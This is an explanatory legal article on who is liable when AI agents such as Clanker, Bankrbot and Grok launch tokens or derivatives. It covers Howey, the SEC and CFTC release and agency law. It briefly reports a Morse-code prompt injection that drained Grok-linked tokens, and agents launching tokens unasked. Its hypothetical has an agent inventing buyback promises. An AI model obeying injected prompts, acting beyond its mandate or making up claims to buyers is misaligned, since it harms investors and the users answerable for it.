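# Who bears legal responsibility when an AI agent issues financial instruments

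## What happens when an AI agent creates a token or a contract at a user's request?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions as well as produce text. Some agents can sign transactions on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central administrator. Since late 2024, people have used such agents to create financial instruments by asking for them in ordinary language. Most of these instruments are tokens, which are transferable units recorded on a blockchain. Anyone can buy them within moments of their creation. A few are contracts that pay out depending on the outcome of an event.

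The legal question is who is responsible when such an instrument breaks securities or derivatives rules, or when its buyers lose money. In an ordinary share offering, a company decides to sell, its directors sign the papers, and a bank finds the buyers. When an AI agent launches a token, possibly none of the parties involved chose the result. The token may come from a stranger's one-line post, a language model that one company trained and another runs, and software whose developers never heard of the token.

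Tokens now appear in very large numbers. *Token Safety Report* (2026), by the blockchain security firm Dedaub, covers 161,427 tokens on four blockchains for the week of 23–29 November 2026. It does not separate tokens launched by AI agents from the rest. The report's percentages imply that only about 2,700 counted as liquid, and 50 of those could be bought but not sold in a test.

### Tokens, wallets and trading pools

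A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written whenever someone calls it. Despite the name, it is not necessarily a legal contract. A token exists inside a smart contract, which records how many units each address owns and updates that record when an owner sends a transfer. A wallet holds the secret key to an address, and any person or software that controls the key can move what the address owns.

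*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes two features of blockchains that matter for liability. First, nobody can ordinarily reverse a transaction or rewrite a smart contract once the network has accepted it, so a court cannot simply order a launch undone. Second, addresses are pseudonymous, so an injured buyer can see every payment on the ledger without knowing who received it, at least until the money passes through an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

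Buyers also need something to trade against. For a new token that is usually a pool, a smart contract that holds a stock of two tokens and sets the price from the quantities it holds. One of the two is the new token and the other is typically WETH, which is ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a form that trades like any other token. The arithmetic is worth a minute, because it explains the large valuations that reporters attach to these launches. Suppose a launch puts 100 billion new tokens and no WETH into a pool and sets the starting value of the whole supply at 10 WETH. In the simplest arrangement the pool then keeps this equation true, trading fees aside:

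(10 + *w*) × *t* = 10 × 100 billion

The price of one token is (10 + *w*) divided by *t*, where *w* is the WETH that buyers have paid in and *t* is the number of tokens left in the pool. Once buyers have paid in 10 WETH, they hold half the tokens and the price has quadrupled. The "market capitalization", meaning price times total supply, is 40 WETH. The buyers' half is worth 20 WETH on paper, but the pool contains only the 10 that they paid. They cannot all sell at the quoted price, and those who sell first get the best price.

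### One launch, step by step

Clanker is a bot on the social network Farcaster that launches tokens, mostly on Base, the blockchain of the American exchange Coinbase. According to Clanker's *Deploying a Token*, to request a token a user tags the bot in a public post and gives a name, a ticker (the short trading symbol) and an optional picture. The guide's example is a request for "a token named myNewToken with the ticker MINE".

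The language model then has a small role, which is to work out from the post the token's name and ticker and whether the author really wants a launch. If any of these is unclear, the bot asks. If it cannot launch the token, it replies with the reason. Otherwise, it passes the details to smart contracts that programmers wrote beforehand, and the model is not involved after that.

Clanker's *Legacy Deployments* describes what that fixed code did in version 3.1, which has since been replaced. The code created 100 billion tokens and allowed no more to be created. If the user asked, it locked up to 30 percent of them in a vault. It put the rest into a new pool on Uniswap, a widely used exchange protocol, at the starting value of 10 WETH in the example above. Whoever holds the receipt for a pool's contents can normally withdraw them. Clanker's code sent the receipt to a smart contract with no withdrawal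 function, so neither the user nor Clanker could later withdraw the pool's contents. Clanker says the current version gives the creator more control over who receives the trading fees, how long any reserved tokens stay locked, and whether the creator makes the first purchase.

Bankr, which also answers posts on X as Bankrbot, works similarly. A user only has to write "Launch a token called FROG", according to Bankr's *How Do I Launch a Token?*. Bankr pays the network's transaction charges and allows an ordinary user 50 launches a day. By default, 85 percent of the supply goes into the pool and 15 percent goes to the creator over two years. The launch runs on Doppler, a protocol for launching tokens through auctions that find a price, according to its *Explainer*. A user can also ask for a pool that trades the new token against a tokenized share of Tesla or Apple. Bankr then checks the user's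 location, measures how easily the share trades, and warns if the market is thin, but still lets the launch go ahead. An operator able to run these checks could also run others before a launch.

Every trade in a Bankr pool carries a 1.2 percent fee, and published accounts of how it is split differ. According to Bankr's guide, the creator gets 95 percent of the fee and Doppler gets 5 percent, with nothing for Bankr. A copy of Bankr's documentation at HivemindOS lists 57 percent for the creator and 36.1 percent for Bankr. Instructions for AI agents on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons, list 20 percent for Bankr when the launch runs through Clanker. These figures probably reflect different dates and launch routes. The difference would matter to a court because a company that takes a third of the fees looks more like a participant in the sale than one that takes none.

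Nobody in this chain examines the token. Base warns developers that the feed of new Bankr launches is unfiltered and that Base has not "vetted, audited, or endorsed" anything on it.

### How much did the AI agent decide?

In the simplest case, the user chooses the token's name and ticker, and the AI agent does little more than take that request in ordinary language and pass it to code that creates the token. The roles are less clear in the well-known launches, and press accounts often disagree about who did what.

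DRB began on 7 March 2025, when a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name a token for Bankrbot to launch. Grok's reply, which the news site ForkLog reproduces, proposed "DebtReliefBot" and the ticker DRB. Bankrbot then issued the token through Clanker. Sources differ on whose instruction it followed. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user deployed the token, while The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) says that Bankrbot acted on Grok's reply. The Block's version fits the payments better, because the creator's fees went to a wallet that Bankr had generated for Grok's account, as Peaster also reports. Somebody from the Bankr community also took part by sending Bankr's own tokens to Grok's wallet, which held fewer than the 5 million that Bankr then required of anyone launching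 a token.

Within three days DRB had a market capitalization of $38 million, and users had prompted Grok into 16 more launches. After one user tried to persuade Grok to hand over about 4 ether in fees, Bankr's anonymous founder stopped the bot from answering Grok, telling The Block that "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". An attacker did exploit this weakness, using a prompt in Morse code to extract 3 billion DRB tokens, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr's team was therefore able to cut off a source of launches, but did so only after 17 launches.

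The LUM token began with a human request that passed through two AI agents, Aether and Clanker. Aether ran on Farcaster using a model from Anthropic, and had been set up by a co-founder of an online community called Higher. On 8 November 2024, the day Clanker opened, a user called naaate asked Aether to think of a name, a symbol and an image, "and then deploy it by tagging @clanker", as ting recounts in *Sorry, I set off the AI agents*. Aether came up with Luminous, or LUM. The Defiant's *Clanker Gives Rise to AI Memecoin Boom on Base* credits Aether with the idea of using Clanker, but the request quoted by ting shows that naaate chose the tool and ordered the launch, while Aether supplied the content. Even so, naaate had no particular token in mind and was "only half-paying attention", according to naaate's own account, *Lum*. Clanker launched a different token, "Cosmic Meme", before Aether's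 was ready.

Bankless' *Making Memecoins in Seconds with AI on Farcaster* reports that LUM reached a market capitalization of $80 million in a week. The creator's share of the fees went to Aether. No formal team stood behind the token, but naaate gradually took on what the article calls "a semi-official role", organizing contests and planning projects to give LUM some value. A buyer looking for a person to sue would notice naaate's involvement.

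Three hours after LUM, Aether's posts led Clanker to launch PARADOX and then twelve more tokens, all in 28 minutes. The two agents were arguing in public about whether Clanker was a paradox, prompted by a post from ting. People had started the conversation, but nobody had asked for a token. Aether's creator found out about the launches afterwards. They ended when Clanker's operators switched it off.

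Token launches by AI agents on their own account became a business in early 2026 with Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built for AI agents only. Clanker's daily count reached 21,870 tokens on 2 February, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. A new service, Clawnch, let bots on Moltbook and elsewhere launch tokens and keep the fees. By the next day it had issued more than 8,600 tokens and earned the agents over $1.3 million. Base tells developers that every Clawnch launch runs through Clanker's contracts. No one knows how many of these launches had no human behind them, because a leak of about 1.5 million access keys had allowed people to post as bots on Moltbook, and a single bot had opened more than 500,000 accounts.

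First reports about who launched a token can be wrong, as happened with CLAWD, one of the most traded tokens of that week. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* reported that Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation had launched it along with an AI agent of the same name. Days later The Defiant reported Griffith's correction that neither he nor the agent had deployed the token. Someone else had, and had directed all the trading fees to the agent. The agent itself was building a prediction market on its own profile picture. Holders would stake tokens on competing pictures, with 65 percent of the stakes going to those who backed the winner and 10 percent to the wallet that won the right to choose. Such a contract depends on an event, so it raises questions under derivatives law that an ordinary token may not.

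Truth Terminal, an earlier and more famous bot, did not launch a token. Its maker, the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey, let it post on X, where it repeatedly brought up an obscene internet joke. In October 2024 an unknown person created a token based on the joke, GOAT, and the bot endorsed it. "It didn't actually make it", Ayrey wrote of the bot and the token, in a post quoted by ForkLog. The Information reported that the bot began promoting GOAT unprompted by Ayrey, but this understates the role other people played. Unchained quotes a message in which Ayrey told the bot about the token before it fully endorsed it, and The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* says that traders who already owned GOAT coaxed the bot into talking about it. The bot's wallet received 1.9 million GOAT tokens, worth about $526,000 when Unchained wrote. Creating an instrument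 and promoting it are separate acts with separate legal rules, and an AI agent can do either one alone.

### Who could be sued, and for what

The user is the person whose prompt leads the AI agent to create the instrument. For LUM this was naaate, and for DRB it was the person who questioned Grok. The operator runs the AI agent and can change, restrict or stop it, as Bankr's and Clanker's teams both did. The model developer trained the underlying language model. Anthropic did this for Aether, while xAI both trained and ran Grok, so one company can hold two roles. Protocol developers wrote the blockchain software, such as Doppler or Uniswap, that creates the instrument or lets people trade it. Clanker involves both an operator and a protocol developer, since the name refers to a bot that somebody operates and also to what Clanker calls "a set of audited smart contracts" that anyone may use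 without the bot.

Token holders may also be responsible if they direct an AI agent by vote, usually through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs a project or treasury through smart contracts and token votes. It may also be that no one is responsible, most obviously when nobody can stop the agent. Securities law uses the term "issuer" for the person it treats as having created and offered a security, and none of these candidates is obviously the issuer. In *Agents Gone Wild*, Olmstead urged people who make tools for agents with wallets to consider whether they would be liable if someone tricked an agent into an illegal payment, though with sanctions in mind more than securities.

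A single launch can create three kinds of liability. Government agencies enforce regulatory liability through penalties, bans and orders to give up profits. Civil liability to buyers means that they sue and a court awards them money. Criminal liability requires a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for securities offences, a willful violation.

The rules also differ in whether they require fault. Selling a security to the public without registering it or qualifying for an exemption brings strict liability under the Securities Act of 1933. The buyer can demand the price back, with interest, without proving that the seller intended harm or was careless. Securities fraud generally requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, falls between the two. When an AI agent is involved, the main dispute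 under strict liability is over who counts as the seller, since nobody's knowledge matters. Fraud can be hard to prove because the software may have made the false statement when no human was aware of it.

Two federal agencies split most of the jurisdiction over these instruments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, including their registration, disclosure and fraud involving them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts such as futures, swaps and event contracts whose value depends on a price, a rate or an event. It can also pursue fraud and manipulation in the commodities themselves. A token is most likely to fall under the SEC's authority as an investment contract, which is roughly an investment in a common enterprise from which buyers expect profit through other people's efforts. A token outside both agencies'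 registration rules can still be used to commit ordinary fraud.

### The café token

A hypothetical case allows each rule to be applied to the same facts. The owner of a café asks an AI agent to launch a token named after the café, and supplies a name, a ticker and a picture. The agent launches it. Then, unprompted, the agent posts about plans the owner never mentioned: "the team" will open three shops and use the revenue to buy tokens back, which would tend to raise their price.

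Buyers pay $400,000 and are left with tokens worth $40,000. The user (the café owner) and the operator (the company that runs the agent) split the $20,000 in trading fees equally. The model developer and the protocol developers receive nothing.

The buyers have therefore lost $360,000. At Bankr's rate of 1.2 percent, fees of $20,000 would mean about $1.7 million of trading, so the tokens changed hands several times, and much of the lost money probably went to traders who bought early and sold to the people now complaining. Those traders may be identifiable only by their addresses on a ledger. If the owner and the operator gave up everything they made, the buyers would recover less than 6 percent of their loss, and anyone who has to cover the rest would have to pay from money that didn't come from the launch.

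In one variant of this case, the café owner wrote the promise about the shops and the buybacks, and the agent only posted it. In the other, the agent started the token launch without being asked, much as Aether and Clanker did with PARADOX.

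## When is the thing the agent created a regulated instrument?

The buyers of the café token can use the Securities Act only if what they bought was a security. The Act defines that word with a long list, mostly of familiar documents such as stock, bonds and notes. A tokenized Tesla share, which Bankr lets users pair with a new token, is a security because the share is one. A token that gives its holder no claim on a business is none of those familiar documents, but the list also includes "investment contract", which Congress left undefined. Almost every American dispute over whether a token is a security is about whether it is an investment contract.

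### The orange groves

The test for an investment contract comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company planted citrus groves in Florida, kept half and sold the rest to the public in narrow, unfenced strips. Salespeople told customers that a grove was not a feasible investment without a service contract, and most buyers signed one with a sister company, usually for ten years with no right to cancel. The sister company took full possession of the land, pooled all the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profits. Most buyers lived outside Florida and knew nothing about growing oranges. The sellers told them that the 1943–44 season had returned 20 percent.

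The Supreme Court treated the land sale and the service contract as a single arrangement, though the lower courts had viewed them separately. It called the arrangement an investment contract, which it defined as a scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of "the promoter or a third party". Nine of the 51 buyers had declined the service contract, but this did not help the company, because the Act prohibits offering unregistered securities as well as selling them. Nor did it matter whether the company had made an honest mistake about the law, so a café owner would not be excused by never having heard of the Securities Act.

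The investment of money is easy to show for the café token, since buyers paid $400,000, but the common enterprise is harder. Howey's companies pooled the fruit and divided the proceeds, and many courts look for something similar, with investors' money pooled and gains and losses shared in proportion. Some accept a link between the investor's fortunes and the promoter's. The SEC used to deny that a common enterprise was a separate requirement, but it gave up that position in March 2026 in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint release with the CFTC that sets out how both agencies now treat tokens.

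A court that took the plan as buyers understood it would probably find a common enterprise, because the tokens are interchangeable and buybacks funded by the shops would have raised the price for every holder. A defendant could argue that the buyers' money was never available to open shops. If the café launch worked as Clanker's did, that money went into a trading pool, and only people selling tokens could take it out. The owner and the operator received $20,000 in fees, which would not pay for three shops.

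Buyers must also expect a profit rather than want the thing itself. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the Supreme Court held that shares in a housing cooperative were not securities, because people bought them to get an apartment. The issuer of a café token that holders could exchange for coffee would have a similar defence, but holders can't exchange this token for anything.

The remaining requirement is that profits come "solely" from the efforts of others. Lower courts relaxed the word "solely" in the early 1970s, because a promoter could otherwise escape the test by giving investors a trivial task. The usual formula comes from a 1973 federal appeals court decision, which asked whether the efforts of people other than the investor were "the undeniably significant ones", meaning the essential managerial efforts on which the enterprise succeeds or fails. Clerical and technical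 work does not count, even if the scheme could not run without it.

### Buyers who do not know the seller

People who buy a token on an exchange or from a pool usually don't know who is taking their money, unlike the people who bought strips of orange grove. In July 2023, two judges of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York (SDNY) disagreed about whether that difference matters.

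Ripple Labs sold XRP, the token of the XRP Ledger blockchain. The SEC alleged that Ripple had received $728 million from institutions under written contracts and $757 million from sales on exchanges, according to SDNY's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ripple Labs, Inc* (2023). Judge Analisa Torres held that the institutional sales were investment contracts and the exchange sales were not. She wrote that a buyer on an exchange "did not know to whom or what it was paying its money", as quoted in Blockworks' *Judge rules in SEC case vs Ripple*. Because the money might have gone to another trader, the buyer could hardly expect Ripple to use the money to increase XRP's value.

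Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff let the SEC proceed against Terraform Labs and its chief executive, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC v. Terraform Labs Pte. Ltd* (2023) recounts. Rakoff expressly rejected the approach in Ripple. Shearman & Sterling's *In Denying Motion To Dismiss In Terraform Cryptocurrency Case* quotes him declining to distinguish between coins "based on their manner of sale", and Ifrah Law's *Terraform Labs Ruling Reels Back Ripple Enthusiasm* quotes his statement that "Howey makes no such distinction between purchasers". Rakoff asked how a reasonable person would understand the defendant's actions and statements, and someone who buys second-hand may have read the same statements as someone who buys from the company. Torres was deciding on the evidence, while Rakoff was deciding a motion to dismiss and had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true.

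No appeals court chose between Torres's and Rakoff's rulings. Torres refused the SEC an early appeal in October 2023. The following August, SDNY's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ripple Labs Inc. et al* (2024) imposed an injunction and a penalty of $125,035,150 on Ripple. Both sides appealed, then dropped their appeals in August 2025. Rakoff held on the full evidence that Terraform had sold unregistered securities, and a jury found the company liable for fraud. One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, so the next judge with a token case may follow either.

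*Ripple* probably does not put a launch outside securities law merely because its buyers are anonymous and deal with a smart contract, as they do in almost every AI-agent launch. Ripple's exchange sales made up less than 1 percent of trading in an established market, so a buyer had no reason to think that Ripple was the seller. The first buyers of the café token, by contrast, knew they were buying tokens that the launch had just put into the pool. Someone who bought a week later, when most of the tokens in the pool came from earlier buyers cashing out, looks much more like Ripple's exchange customers. Under *Terraform*, the early and late buyers would have equally strong claims if they had seen the same promises.

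### The SEC's five categories

In its March 2026 release, which took effect on 23 March, the SEC sorts tokens into five categories and says which are securities in themselves.

| Category | Where its value comes from | A security in itself? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | The operation of a working blockchain system, plus supply and demand | No | Bitcoin, ether, Dogecoin, XRP |
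| Digital collectible | Artistic, social or entertainment appeal | No | CryptoPunks, the meme coin WIF |
| Digital tool | A practical use, such as a ticket or membership | No | Ethereum Name Service domain names |
| Stablecoin | A design meant to hold a steady price, usually against the dollar | Depends on its terms and issuer | Payment stablecoins |
| Digital security | The rights of an ordinary security in token form | Yes | A tokenized share |

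Some tokens fit more than one category and some fit none. XRP is now named as a digital commodity, five years after the SEC sued over its sale.

Most tokens that AI agents launch are meme coins, which the SEC counts as digital collectibles. A meme coin is themed on a joke, character or event, and its creator hopes that an enthusiastic online community will buy and trade it. SEC staff set out the reasoning in the February 2025 *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*. Buyers' money is not pooled for promoters to spend on developing a business, and the price depends on speculation and mood, as with a collectible. Promoting the coin on social media and getting exchanges to list it would probably not change this. The statement had no legal force, and it excluded products that use the "meme coin" label as a disguise. The 2026 release supersedes the statement and has more weight because the Commission itself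 adopted it.

On this view, DRB and PARADOX were collectibles, and so was LUM on the day it launched. An AI agent can still turn a collectible into a security, even if that security is not a share. If it split one digital artwork into a thousand tokens, for instance, each token could be an investment contract, because the token holders may depend on someone else to manage the artwork.

### Which promises turn a token into an investment

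A token in one of the first three categories can still be the subject of an investment contract, just as the Florida orange groves were. Those contracts were securities even though the land was not. According to the SEC and CFTC release, a token becomes subject to an investment contract when an issuer induces people to invest in a common enterprise by promising essential managerial efforts from which they would reasonably expect a profit. Without such a promise, the SEC considers it unreasonable to expect profits from the arrangement.

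The promise must come from the issuer or someone with the issuer's authority. Predictions from enthusiasts and unconnected token holders do not count unless the issuer authorized or colluded in spreading them. In footnote 83, "issuer" includes "affiliates and agents of the issuer or a promoter". The grammar leaves it unclear whether a promoter counts as an issuer for this purpose or only the promoter's affiliates and agents do.

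The promise also has to reach buyers before or at the time of the sale. Later promises do not convert an earlier sale into a securities sale. People who bought LUM in the first hours therefore could not rely on the contests and projects that naaate, the user who had asked for a token, organized afterwards. In the café case, the AI agent launched the token before posting about the shops, so anyone who bought in between has no claim on this theory.

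The SEC also considers where the promise appears. It counts promises made in contracts, private messages to buyers, regulatory filings, documents clearly attributable to the issuer, and public channels the issuer regularly uses, such as its website or official social media accounts. Whether a promise made elsewhere counts depends on how widely it spread and how the issuer normally communicates.

Finally, the SEC looks at how detailed the promise is. A plan with milestones, a timetable, named staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit is likely to create a reasonable expectation, unlike a promise with "no semblance of an actionable business plan". Oddly, this means a swindler who invents a detailed plan is more likely to have sold a security than one who promises riches in general terms, although the buyers may lose just as much in either case.

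The SEC also treats an investment contract as ended once the issuer has done what it promised, or has publicly and unambiguously abandoned the plan. Later sales of the token are then no longer treated as securities sales, but earlier buyers keep whatever rights they had. A café owner who discovers the posts about the shops should therefore deny them quickly and prominently. A denial would protect the owner against claims from later buyers and would be evidence that the owner never authorized the promise.

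### How firm are these rules?

The release does not bind a court as a statute would. It is an interpretive rule, which the SEC can issue without consulting the public first. The SEC also acknowledges in the release that *Howey* remains binding precedent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The release is therefore a better guide to how the SEC will act than to how a judge will rule in a lawsuit brought by buyers.

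The Supreme Court's test covers profits from the efforts of a promoter or a third party, and the Court described it as a flexible principle that could adapt to "countless and variable schemes". The SEC now looks almost entirely at the issuer's own promises. This difference could decide the café case, because lawyers for the buyers would rely on the Court's older and broader wording.

Congress has not settled the matter. The CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would divide authority over tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, but opponents blocked it in the Senate on 15 September 2026. The SEC proposed a rule, Regulation Crypto Assets, on 18 August 2026. It would cap exempt offerings at $5 million over four years or $75 million in 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026). The comment period closed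 on 20 October and the rule remains a proposal. At $400,000, the café token would fit under either cap. But exemptions from registration usually come with conditions, and someone can meet those conditions only if they know an offering is taking place.

### The promise that nobody made

In the main version of the café case, the AI agent made up the three shops and the buybacks. Under the SEC's approach, the buyers need those claims to count as the issuer's promises rather than a third party's.

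They have a decent argument. The same software described the plan and launched the token, and an account that announces a launch and then posts project news is about as official a channel as a small token ever has. The SEC counts promises made on an issuer's behalf as well as the issuer's own. Buyers had no reason to suspect that the owner and the AI agent had different plans, and the *Howey* test is about what buyers could reasonably expect.

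The owner would answer that the SEC lets buyers rely on an issuer's promise because the issuer decides what work it will do. Here, nobody had decided to open three shops, and the owner had authorized only a name, a ticker and a picture. The "agents" in footnote 83 are legal agents, who act for a principal and under its control, and whether software can bring its user or operator within that rule is a question for agency law. The request on Clanker is also a public post, so a careful buyer could have looked it up and seen that the owner had promised nothing. Buyers also know that language models invent things, which makes it less reasonable to rely on a bot's business plan.

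All of this assumes that the owner is the issuer. If a court found that the operator was the issuer, the AI agent's account would be the operator's own channel, and the operator could not easily describe its software as an unconnected enthusiast.

The account the AI agent posts from may matter most. If it runs the café's own social media account, an ordinary reader will take its posts as the café's. If it is a launch bot that answers thousands of strangers, few readers would assume it has access to each one's plans. Even if a court attributed the promise to the owner, the promise gives only a number of shops and a way for holders to profit, with no dates, staff or money. So the SEC would probably treat this version of the café token as a collectible. The outcome of a private suit under *Howey* would be harder to predict, particularly if the posts came from the café's account.

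The buyers have a stronger case in the variant where the owner wrote the promise and the AI agent only posted it, because the owner's authority is then beyond dispute and the software is only a way of publishing. The defence would have to rely on the missing details and on doubt about whether there was a common enterprise. If the owner had added a lease, an opening date and a budget, the token would very likely have been the subject of an investment contract.

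If the AI agent launched the token without being asked, any promise to buyers cannot be attributed to a user. Either the operator is the issuer or there may be no issuer, in which case the SEC's test cannot be applied. *Howey* does not use the word "issuer" in its definition, so a court could still ask whether somebody led the buyers to expect a profit from someone else's work, though it would then have to identify a defendant.

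### Can an AI agent be one of the "others"?

The café promise depended on human work, since people would have to open the shops. Suppose the AI agent had instead promised to do the work itself by holding the token's treasury, trading with it, and spending the gains on buybacks whenever it judged the price too low. Buyers would then be relying on software for their profit, and no court has directly decided whether that counts as relying on "the efforts of others."

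The argument that the "efforts of others" must be the efforts of other people starts from how the SEC treats automatic systems. The SEC says the value of a digital commodity comes from the "programmatic operation" of a network and not from anyone's management. It reasons similarly about staking, in which owners lock up tokens to help a blockchain validate transactions and earn rewards for it. When a company stakes its customers' tokens for them, the SEC calls this an administrative or ministerial activity. One type of provider decides only whose computer to use, and the SEC accepts that software may make that decision. If smart contracts can take deposits, issue receipts and pay out rewards without supplying any managerial effort, an AI agent looks at first like another piece of code that does what its makers wrote.

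But the staking rules depend on how much there is to decide, not on whether humans are involved. A company falls outside the SEC's interpretation if it chooses "whether, when, or how much" of a customer's holding to stake, or if it guarantees the size of the reward. In mining, where computers compete to add transactions to a blockchain, the SEC sees no managerial effort as long as participants contribute their own computing power, but it does if they passively rely on a mining pool's operator for that effort. An AI agent that decides when to trade and how much to spend on buybacks has the kind of discretion that takes a staking company outside the SEC's interpretation.

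The purpose of the test supports the same conclusion. The 1973 formula refers to efforts by "those other than the investor" in order to establish whether buyers have handed over control as well as money. Holders of the treasury token would be as passive as the hotel guests in Florida. They would also need the same information as any investor, such as what the manager may do with the money and how it has performed. The SEC has already sued over schemes that promised profits from software. In 2021 it charged the promoters of BitConnect, who had advertised returns from a trading bot, with selling unregistered securities. However, people ran that scheme, and the SEC alleged that they took the money without using it for trading as promised, so the case offers little guidance on a bot that actually manages funds by itself.

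Often there is no need to decide whether an AI agent can be the "other" whose efforts buyers rely on, because the people behind it do work that matters. The operator chooses the model, writes its instructions, pays for it to run and corrects its mistakes. If buyers are counting on that work, the operator is the "other" and the software is its tool. The question has to be answered only when nobody maintains the agent or can change what it does. Even then, whether a manager exercises discretion is a better test than whether it is human. Otherwise, a promoter could avoid the Securities Act by replacing the fund manager with a language model, even though the investors' position would be the same.

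This does little to help the buyers of the actual café token. The AI agent launched the token and posted about it, but launching is technical work, and the SEC's staff regarded online promotion as insufficient. The buyers' case therefore has to rest on the promised shops. The absence of a "team" does not by itself defeat that case, because an investment contract depends on what buyers could reasonably expect at the time of sale, not on whether anyone later did the work.

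### Bets, futures and prediction markets

A user can also ask an AI agent for a derivative contract, in which case the main statute is the Commodity Exchange Act. Whether a token falls under securities law depends largely on what people said about it, but a derivative is regulated because of its terms. An AI agent that produces a swap has therefore created a regulated instrument, even if it never posts anything about it.

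The Act's definition of "commodity" covers wheat, cotton and other farm products, along with nearly all other goods, services, rights and interests in which futures trade now or may trade later. The two agencies say in their release that any token that is not a security could qualify, except a payment stablecoin from an approved issuer. The café token might qualify even though no futures trade on it. In a 2018 case about My Big Coin, a token which also had none, a federal court in Massachusetts held that it was enough that futures traded on virtual currencies as a class.

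Selling a commodity for immediate delivery does not by itself require registration with the CFTC, so an ordinary token launch creates no derivative. An order for coffee beans to arrive in March doesn't create one either, because the Act excludes genuine sales for later delivery. But if a seller offers an ordinary customer tokens on credit or margin, the Act applies most of the rules for futures unless the customer actually receives the tokens within 28 days.

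A future is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a later date for a price fixed now. The Act gives no complete definition, and courts look for standard terms and for parties who intend to settle in cash or cancel out their positions rather than deliver the commodity. In crypto the usual form is the perpetual future, which never expires. Suppose an AI agent writes a smart contract that lets a trader deposit $100 and take a $1,000 position in the café token. The trader gains $50 if the token rises 5 percent and loses the whole deposit if it falls 10 percent. Every few hours, traders on one side pay those on the other a small amount, which keeps the contract's price close to the token's. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a future or a swap, but it is a derivative either way.

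"Swap" is the wider term. It includes options, exchanges of payments that follow a price or rate, and any payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The last category covers many event contracts, the instruments people trade on prediction markets. Contracts sold by the café owner's AI agent that paid $1 if a second shop opened by June would almost certainly be swaps, because opening a shop has an obvious commercial consequence.

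The contest that the CLAWD agent was building over its own profile picture is a more doubtful case. It looks like a bet, because backers of the winning picture would have shared most of the stakes. But it is hard to name an economic consequence of one picture beating another, so the contest may not have been a swap. In that case, state gambling law might apply instead. The boundary between swaps and gambling is unsettled even for large, licensed businesses. In 2025, federal judges disagreed about whether states could apply their gambling laws to sports contracts on a CFTC-regulated exchange. The CFTC can also ban event contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or crime if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

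Futures must trade on an exchange that the CFTC has approved as a designated contract market. So must a swap if either party is an ordinary person. To fall outside this rule, an individual generally needs more than $10 million in discretionary investments, or $5 million when hedging a risk. Platforms where only such wealthy or professional parties trade swaps can register as swap execution facilities instead. Firms that take customers' orders and money for these trades must register separately. A smart contract that an AI agent has just deployed has none of these approvals, so offering the café bet to anyone with a wallet would break the Act even if its terms were honest.

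If the contract refers to a security, the SEC has jurisdiction. A perpetual future on a tokenized Tesla share would be a security-based swap or a security future. The public may trade these only on regulated exchanges, and a security-based swap offered to the public must also be registered under the Securities Act. The same rules could apply to a bet on the price of the café token if the token were still the subject of an investment contract.

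### Fraud without a security

If a court decides that the café token is a collectible, the buyers lose their right to a refund under the Securities Act, and the SEC's fraud rules do not apply. But the statement about the three shops was still false, and several other laws cover false statements made to sell things that are not securities.

The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in the sale of any commodity in interstate commerce, but it must prove intent or recklessness. Federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, but they must prove that the defendant meant to defraud. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. New York's attorney general can also act against deceptive practices without proving intent under the Martin Act, a state law that covers commodities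 as well as securities.

The buyers themselves would have to sue under state law, for fraud, negligent misrepresentation or breach of a consumer protection statute. Some consumer protection statutes do not require intent, so a claim under one of them is the most promising when software made the false statement. A fraud claim would require proof that a person knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and the café owner may not have read the posts until the money was gone.

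## Are the AI agent's acts legally someone else's acts?

No human wrote the post about the three shops, so the buyers need a rule that makes the AI agent's words count as the owner's or the operator's. The obvious candidate is agency law, under which one person, the principal, is legally responsible for what another person, the legal agent, does on the principal's behalf. American courts often take the rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not a statute, and a court may depart from it.

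### How one person comes to answer for another

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency by consent and control. The principal agrees that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. Suppose, for example, that the café owner had hired a human freelancer to launch the token and supplied the same name, ticker and picture, and that the freelancer then invented the three shops and the buybacks.

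Actual authority depends on what the freelancer reasonably believed the owner wanted, judging by the owner's words and conduct. A freelancer hired to launch a token can probably assume that the owner wants a post announcing it. The freelancer could not reasonably infer permission to commit the café's future revenue, so the promise falls outside actual authority.

The freelancer has apparent authority if something the owner said or did leads buyers to reasonably believe that the freelancer speaks for the café. Handing over the login to the café's social media account would be enough. If the freelancer merely claimed to speak for the café while posting from a personal account, there would be no apparent authority, because a legal agent's own claims cannot create it.

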